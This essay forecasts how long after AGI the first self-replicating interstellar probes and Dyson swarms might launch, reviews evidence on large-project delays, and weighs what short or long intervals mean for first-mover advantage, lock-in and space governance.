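On these numbers, there is a 28% chance that nobody ever launches a replicating probe and a 44% chance that nobody ever builds the swarm. Leaving out "never" makes a forecast look more precise than it is. Ordinary space projects fail fairly often, even after governments have paid for years of work. Of 52 major NASA projects that left GAO's reviews between 2009 and 2026, NASA cancelled three, and two more launched but didn't reach orbit. In the latest review, NASA had cancelled, paused or stopped work on eight of 36.

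Binder, however, argues that some country would always allow the robots. This is a good reason to assign a high probability to an industrial explosion once it is feasible. The argument is weaker for probes, because a country that doesn't send one would not notice any loss for decades.

The table can also help check other people's forecasts. In the fast case, mining on Mercury starts three years after AGI, so a swarm would be under construction within five. If there is a 10% chance that anyone would start that soon in the fast case, the 0.3% on will_aldred's Metaculus question implies only a 3% chance of the fast case (own calculation). Someone who thinks 3% is too low should also think 0.3% is too low, unless they think hardly anyone would want a swarm.

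### Common errors

Adding up the durations of overlapping steps makes the forecast too long. In the middle case, research, industry, tests and negotiations add up to about 49 years, more than twice the 23 years on the critical path (own calculation). Counting robot growth and electricity growth one after the other is a subtler form of the same mistake. In Binder's model they happen at the same time, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

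Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong forecast when the events aren't independent. Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, by the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, estimates that one very large project in ten is on budget, one in ten is on time and one in ten delivers its promised benefits, so about one in a thousand manages all three. The last figure assumes that the three are independent, but a well-run project is more likely to achieve all of them. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that 0.5% of a larger set of more than 22,000 projects did all three, five times that estimate. The two sets differ in other ways, so not all of the gap comes from assuming independence.

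Treating research, industry, testing and politics as independent could badly distort a forecast about AGI. If each had a 15% chance of going fast, multiplying those chances would give a 0.05% chance that all four do. But very capable AI would speed up most of them together, so the true figure could be a hundred times higher.

Armstrong and Sandberg wrote that humanity could probably colonise other galaxies "should we want to", given assumptions such as better automation. Readers tend to overlook these conditions and take the feasibility study for a prediction. For example, a reply in tmazanec1's 2015 forum thread *Intergalactic colonization and the Fermi Paradox* described the 31 years needed to take Mercury apart as "starting from scratch", although the calculation begins with a working mine and fully automated machines.

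The forum post *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that if developing space this century was plausible, doing it within two decades is now plausible too, since "a century might only take a decade". That speed-up is for research, but the post applies it to everything. In the middle case, AI does a hundred years of research in eleven years, and the probe still doesn't leave until year 23.

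The middle case needs 8.8 doublings of energy output, which would take 15.8 years because the early doublings are slow. If output instead doubled every year from the day AGI arrives, the same growth would take 8.8 years (own calculation).

A delay of a few years matters when forecasting the interval between AGI and the first launch. If robots took three years longer to arrive, the fast launch would slip from eight years after AGI to eleven (own calculation). Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting AGI a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but this is right only for forecasting a calendar date.

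**Trusting the schedule.** This error has the best evidence behind it, and the evidence is bad news for most plans.

### How late big projects run

According to the Project Management Institute, Alexander Budzier of Oxford reports that half of the 22,000 projects came in on or under budget, but only 8% were also on time. Similarly, strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of the 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's database went over budget, over schedule or both. Performance varies greatly by project type. Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects* ranks nuclear plants, Olympic Games and dams among the worst, and high-speed rail in the middle. A first interstellar launcher has more in common with a nuclear plant than with a road.

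These databases mostly count how many projects miss their targets, and don't show by how many years. NASA's record is more useful for estimating the length of delays. Of the four major projects that finished during GAO's latest review, a probe that studies the edge of the heliosphere launched three months early, while the Orion crew capsule, a quiet supersonic aircraft and a radar satellite built with India were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late. Twelve of the 18 projects in the review show no delay, but NASA has cancelled, stopped or begun to reassess five of those, and none of the other seven has launched yet.

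Delays also build up early. In one of GAO's first reviews, reproduced in National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, ten of 13 projects had grown in cost or schedule. Those ten were 11 months late on average against plans only two or three years old, so they were slipping by four or five months a year (own calculation). Cost overruns are concentrated in a few projects. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects accounted for almost half of all overruns since 2009, so an average gives a poor idea of how badly a single launcher could go wrong.

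AI might improve on this record. Budzier says that typical projects spend 3–5% of their cost on planning and the most successful ones 20–30%, and AI would make planning very cheap. But planning wouldn't have prevented every delay. The radar satellite lost three months while engineers checked that its rocket was safe, because the launch of another Indian mission had failed.

According to Budzier, the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is a team that calls its project unique, because it then stops learning from earlier ones. The builders of the first interstellar probe would have more reason than any earlier team to call their project unique, but they should still assume that it will be late. If research, industry and life tests in the middle case all took 50% longer, the launch would move from year 23 to year 31 (own calculation).

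### Signs to watch

Most inputs will be observable years before any launch. The table shows how many years each sign should shift the middle case if nothing else changes (own calculation).

| Sign | Probe | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical experiments run five times faster than today | −6 | 0 |
| Physical experiments run no faster than today, even after AGI | +10 | +3 |
| AI makes thinking ten times faster, then stalls | +7 | +2 |
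| Robots can't replace workers until ten years after AGI | +1 | +3 |
| A factory off the Earth turns rock into working collectors within a year | 0 | −15 |
| Foil-weight collectors fail, and builders need the heavy kind | 0 | +230 |
| Governments start 12 years of talks only when the hardware is ready | +10 | +10 |

The speed of physical experiments deserves the most attention for the probe, because in the middle case any delay in research delays the probe. Data on how long laboratories take to develop a new alloy, battery or engine from start to finish would be useful evidence.

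The thinking speed-up could stall for reasons unrelated to space. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord says self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he thinks one is credible enough to prepare for. He also supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. If governments adopted either before AGI, it would mostly move the calendar date, as Plan A would.

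The main indicator to follow for industry is the doubling time of the world's stock of robots, most recently six years. A doubling time below two years would suggest that machines had begun to build machines. Electricity output is a slower but more reliable indicator. If a country with AGI hadn't doubled its electricity output within about seven years, the middle case would be too optimistic about industry.

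NASA may reuse parts of its paused lunar space station to demonstrate a nuclear reactor powering an electric thruster, according to GAO. Such a craft would be far too slow to reach another star in a useful time, but a reactor that ran unattended for years would be modest early evidence about a part that a replicating probe would need.

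## What the interval means for lock-in and first movers

The date of the first launch matters to people who think about the long-term future mainly because it affects who would be in charge of expansion. If expansion began within a few years of AGI, the countries and companies leading in AI and rocketry at that moment would run it. Some writers fear they could then keep what they took for as long as civilisation lasts. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain that comes from acting before rivals do, and lock-in is a state of affairs, such as who holds power, that becomes extremely hard to reverse. The argument that one leads to the other has four premises:

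1. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use are in space.
2. Whoever reaches them first can keep them.
3. A short interval lets one actor reach them before others can respond.
4. The resulting division of space is very hard to undo.

The claim about resources is the safest. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed towards each of these galaxies would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That figure leaves out braking and launcher losses. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, which includes both, is six hours of the Sun's output, which is still very little energy for reaching so many galaxies.

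MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a land grab in space to Russia's expansion. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Its political system has collapsed more than once since, but modern Russia still owes much of its power to that land. In space, a country could gain far more without fighting anyone, because nobody owns the resources yet.

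### Holding a star system

MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems appear to be defence-dominant, meaning that protecting one takes fewer resources than seizing it. A forum essay on competition in space gives several reasons. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago and can't know what defences its weapons will meet. A field of debris around the system would absorb the first beams or projectiles and warn the defenders. Defenders can repair damage with sunlight and nearby rock, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space and then occupy the damaged system. The essayist guesses that a defender needs about a fifth of the attacker's energy, and perhaps only a twentieth.

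Those ratios are not based on a calculation, and they apply to a mature system with its own Dyson swarm. The essayist expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker, and thinks a new settlement might need about 20 years to build even a primitive swarm. If the one-to-five ratio is right, a power that controlled the Sun's full output could overwhelm a colony until the colony captured about 20% of its own star's light (own calculation).

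Easy defence would also protect latecomers. A small group that reached a single star could hold it against the owner of a neighbouring star just as easily as that owner could hold its own. So defence dominance would preserve the first division of the stars, but it wouldn't give them all to one owner. To get them all, the leader would have to arrive nearly everywhere first or stop everyone else from leaving the solar system. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill makes only the narrower claim that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their owners could hold the starting distribution indefinitely, and that even if they traded or gave some systems away, the final distribution would depend heavily on the first.

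### The contest on Earth comes first

The same forum essay divides the struggle over the future into three stages. First, someone could win control of the Earth with superintelligence or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone could win the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the contest moves to the galaxy. The essayist guesses that the contest for the Earth will settle about 70% of the long-run outcome, the contest for the solar system about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost none.

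The essayist explains why the galaxy matters so little by imagining two rivals around 2040. One sends a probe to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there, while the other builds a swarm at home. The home builder can interfere with the laser that pushes the probe, and will soon have enough energy to launch probes to thousands of stars. If this is right, the outcome depends mainly on when self-expanding industry starts in space, and very little on the first interstellar launch. In the fast case of the combined forecast, mining on Mercury begins three years after AGI, five years before the first replicating probe leaves.

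Power might already be settled by then. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, examines how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AGI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, growth may speed up as the economy gets larger, and a bigger country would then pull away. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

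Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 units of output and share neither goods nor technology. Choose k so that the larger economy would become infinite after ten years. After nine years it has 600 units and its rival has 100, so its share has risen from 60% to 86%. Five weeks before the ten years are up, its share is 98% (own calculation). Real economies can't become infinite, but by then the leader has grown only a hundredfold. Solar power on land would allow roughly 300-fold growth, so the leader could win before it ran out of Earth.

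Davidson considers several objections to this. One is that countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. He replies that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%, if its output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's. Cutting off trade would also hurt, since no country makes everything it needs, but the harm might last only weeks if the economy was doubling that fast.

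He finds copying a harder problem. The leader has to invent new technologies, while other countries can buy, steal or reverse-engineer them. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and many of the first advanced robots would be German. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips.

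A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a forum version of the essay, expects copying to get much harder once AIs have replaced human researchers, because spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Davidson also considers whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system, and leaves the question open. If every country took space resources in proportion to its economy, expansion wouldn't concentrate power further, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. A technological lead shrinks once the leader reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. But if countries divided the solar system this way while the leader had 90% of world output, the leader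 would keep 90% of the resources even after the others caught up.

The best reason to care about the interval between AGI and interstellar expansion, even if the Earth comes first, is that a short interval makes it more likely that space is divided while the leader's advantage is near its peak, whereas a long one gives others time to catch up before expansion begins.

### How long a lead has to be

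When industry grows exponentially, a head start puts the leader ahead by as many doublings as fit into it. Suppose two rivals build identical industries in space, one starting earlier than the other, and both grow at the same rate until together they capture all the sunlight. The table shows the share of the sunlight that the first to start ends up with (own calculation).

| Doubling time | One month's lead | One year's lead | Five years' lead |
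|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 68% | 99.99% | practically all |
| 6 months | 53% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 51% | 67% | 97% |
| 30 years | 50% | 51% | 53% |

A one-month lead matters only if industry doubles within weeks, but a one-year lead matters at any growth rate that forecasters would call an industrial explosion. Using a model based on the 2013 swarm calculation, the essayist estimates that a rival who reacted four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much as the first mover ($40 billion instead of $500 million).

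The essayist puts the chance that someone could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining at about 20%. One critic replied that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that factions who knew a one-year lead was decisive wouldn't let anyone gain one. Another compared the gap between today's space projects and the factory the plan needs to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. These replies make a secret start less plausible, but they do less to rule out a lead that everyone can see and nobody can close in time.

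The United States may have such a lead in rockets. According to the space blog Behind the Black, SpaceX launched 168 rockets in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried more than 70% of all payload. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, Davidson and the former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99%, and whether the United States could then keep rivals out of space. To go from 70% to 99%, SpaceX would have to carry more than 40 times as much while everyone else's payload stayed the same (own calculation).

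Others are also making progress. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026) notes that China first recovered an orbital-class booster in the summer of 2026, and that the Chinese start-up LandSpace recovered one within weeks. China reached this milestone a little over ten years after SpaceX, which first landed an orbital booster in December 2015. In the week LandSpace recovered its booster, President Trump set a target of more than 1,000 American launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

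Rivals could also resist being locked out. Parrack and Davidson discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but to hold back from using them. The first-mover advantages they discuss include scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from each attempt, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Once factories in space use local material, launch capacity matters much less, so the lead in rockets mostly helps its holder build the first factory sooner.

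### Months of lead, centuries of travel

A head start matters less in interstellar expansion. If rivals travel at equal speeds, a one-year lead helps only if the first colony can make itself safe within a year, and the essayist estimates 20 years for a primitive swarm.

The incentive trap can also erase the head start, because faster probes launched later can overtake earlier ones. If two probes left for the far edge of the Milky Way together, one travelling at 99.9% of light speed would arrive about 680 years before one travelling at 99%, ignoring braking (own calculation). Launching early is therefore a poor way to win the galaxy unless probe speeds have already stopped rising. An actor with most of the Sun's energy could win it by launching more and better probes, or by stopping everyone else's.

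### What would make the division last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if people could not have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, and only a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely afterwards. The people in power might still be able to change it, but they almost certainly won't.

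Sceptics point out that no arrangement in history has lasted forever. Forethought replies that past arrangements failed for reasons that technology could remove: rulers die, their successors want different things, and outsiders invade. After AGI, a dominant government could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and put that AGI in charge of the police and army. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't drifted.

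A government could achieve lock-in on Earth soon after AGI, so a long interval before the first launch doesn't guarantee that the future will stay open for long. Expanding into space would add protection from outsiders, and settlers could carry copies of the system that enforces the lock-in.

Ordinary ownership is a weaker way of making a division last. In an online debate about who would own the galaxies, sceptics argued that ownership depends on someone able and willing to enforce it, and that a superintelligence in control of the world would have little reason to do so. One participant thought there was a more than 90% chance that a superintelligence would ignore property rights, but said that a small group with an obedient superintelligence might divide the universe among its members and then build AIs to guard each share. Another argued that an AI that followed its developer's written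 rules, including the rule not to break the law, might preserve something close to today's property system because nobody would have time to replace it.

In both of these stories, owners keep their galaxies because of the instructions someone gave the AI. Arriving first or holding legal title would protect them only if the AI respected their claim. This weakens the idea that whoever gets there first can keep what they find, and it makes controlling the AI more important than controlling the rockets.

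Law could still matter before anyone has that much power. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill proposes an international understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that makes "seizers keepers" grabs clearly illegal. If that regime is likely to break down anyway, he wants people to work out a good alternative in advance. He and Moorhouse expect a clear violation would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could. Such a rule could therefore work even if the eventual winner would have ignored it.

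### What waiting would cost

The argument so far favours slowing down, or at least agreeing on rules first. The usual case against delay is the yearly loss of reachable galaxies as the universe expands. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord calculates that even a craft travelling at light speed could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. In today's distances, that radius shrinks by one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

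3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

If 10 billion galaxies are reachable, a one-year delay puts about two of them out of reach (own calculation), slightly more than with Armstrong and Sandberg's smaller count. Stars also burn fuel while nobody uses their light, which adds a loss of similar size, since the Sun's lifetime is about ten billion years.

Even these small shares are enormous in absolute terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, counting simulated ones. He still concluded that anyone trying to maximize value should put safety ahead of speed. By his estimate, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's radius gives a similar answer, since it would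 take a delay of about 55 million years to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies (own calculation).

A 500-year delay would therefore lose only about one part in 11 million of what is reachable, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of ruining the whole future by more than that. But if a civilisation confined to one star system had a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, waiting 500 years would lose 0.05% of the expected future, more than 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach (own calculation). The essayist also mentions the danger that a world government strong enough to prevent interstellar travel might be extremely stable, and that civilisation could stagnate under it.

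People who care only about those already alive lose very little from a later launch, as long as it doesn't also delay the medicine and wealth AGI might bring.

### Intervals of 5, 50 and 500 years

The table counts from AGI to the first launch of replicating probes, and uses the figure of 10 billion reachable galaxies (own calculation).

| Interval | What there is time for | Galaxies lost | Present actions it favours |
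|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | one quick treaty, if talks start at once | 9 | agree on rules before AGI, and keep control of AI and launchers from falling to one group |
| 50 years | slow treaties, several changes of government, rivals copying the leader | 90 | prevent lock-in on Earth, and make new institutions temporary |
| 500 years | many rounds of new laws, technologies and moral ideas | 900 | avoid extinction and irreversible choices, and leave space law to later generations |

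If the interval is five years, any agreement as difficult as START I, which took more than a decade, would have to be ready before AGI arrives. The present American lead in rockets, if it is about ten years, would probably outlast the interval. Industry would also have to double in well under a year, and if it doubled every six months, a one-year lead would give the leader 80% of the Sun. Whoever controlled the leading AI projects would then have a good chance of controlling space as well. Preventing AI-assisted coups and sharing control of those projects would therefore do more to keep one group from controlling space than most space policy would. The useful space measures are those that countries can adopt now, such as outlawing grabs for space resources or agreeing on rules that take effect when industry in space starts to grow quickly.

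**A fifty-year interval** probably means slower growth. With one doubling every five years, a one-year lead would give the leader only about 53% of the Sun (own calculation), and followers would have decades to copy the leader's robots and rockets. Even negotiations as slow as those on the Law of the Sea could finish with nearly thirty years to spare. The greater danger is that someone takes permanent control of the Earth during the wait, which would decide the contest over space before it began. That is a reason to limit AI-run armies and police, and to give any powerful new institution an expiry date. Governments could wait to allocate stars until they knew more, though rules for asteroid mining would already be setting precedents.

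If interstellar expansion begins 500 years after AGI, a space treaty signed in the 2020s is unlikely to last any better than the Treaty of Tordesillas did, unless AGI enforces it. But enforcement would bind people for 500 years to rules written before anyone had settled another star, which is close to what opponents of lock-in worry about. Work to prevent extinction or a permanent dictatorship would keep its value over 500 years, because neither can easily be undone.

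Planners can weigh several possible intervals instead of choosing one. The rough combined forecast was a 3% chance that a replicating probe leaves within ten years of AGI and a 25% chance that one leaves within 50. If the interval is long, people living then can write the rules for space themselves, with better information. If it is five years, almost all the useful preparation has to happen before AGI. Most of the value of working on space rules today therefore comes from the short intervals, even though they are unlikely. Work to prevent lock-in on Earth is useful however long the interval is.
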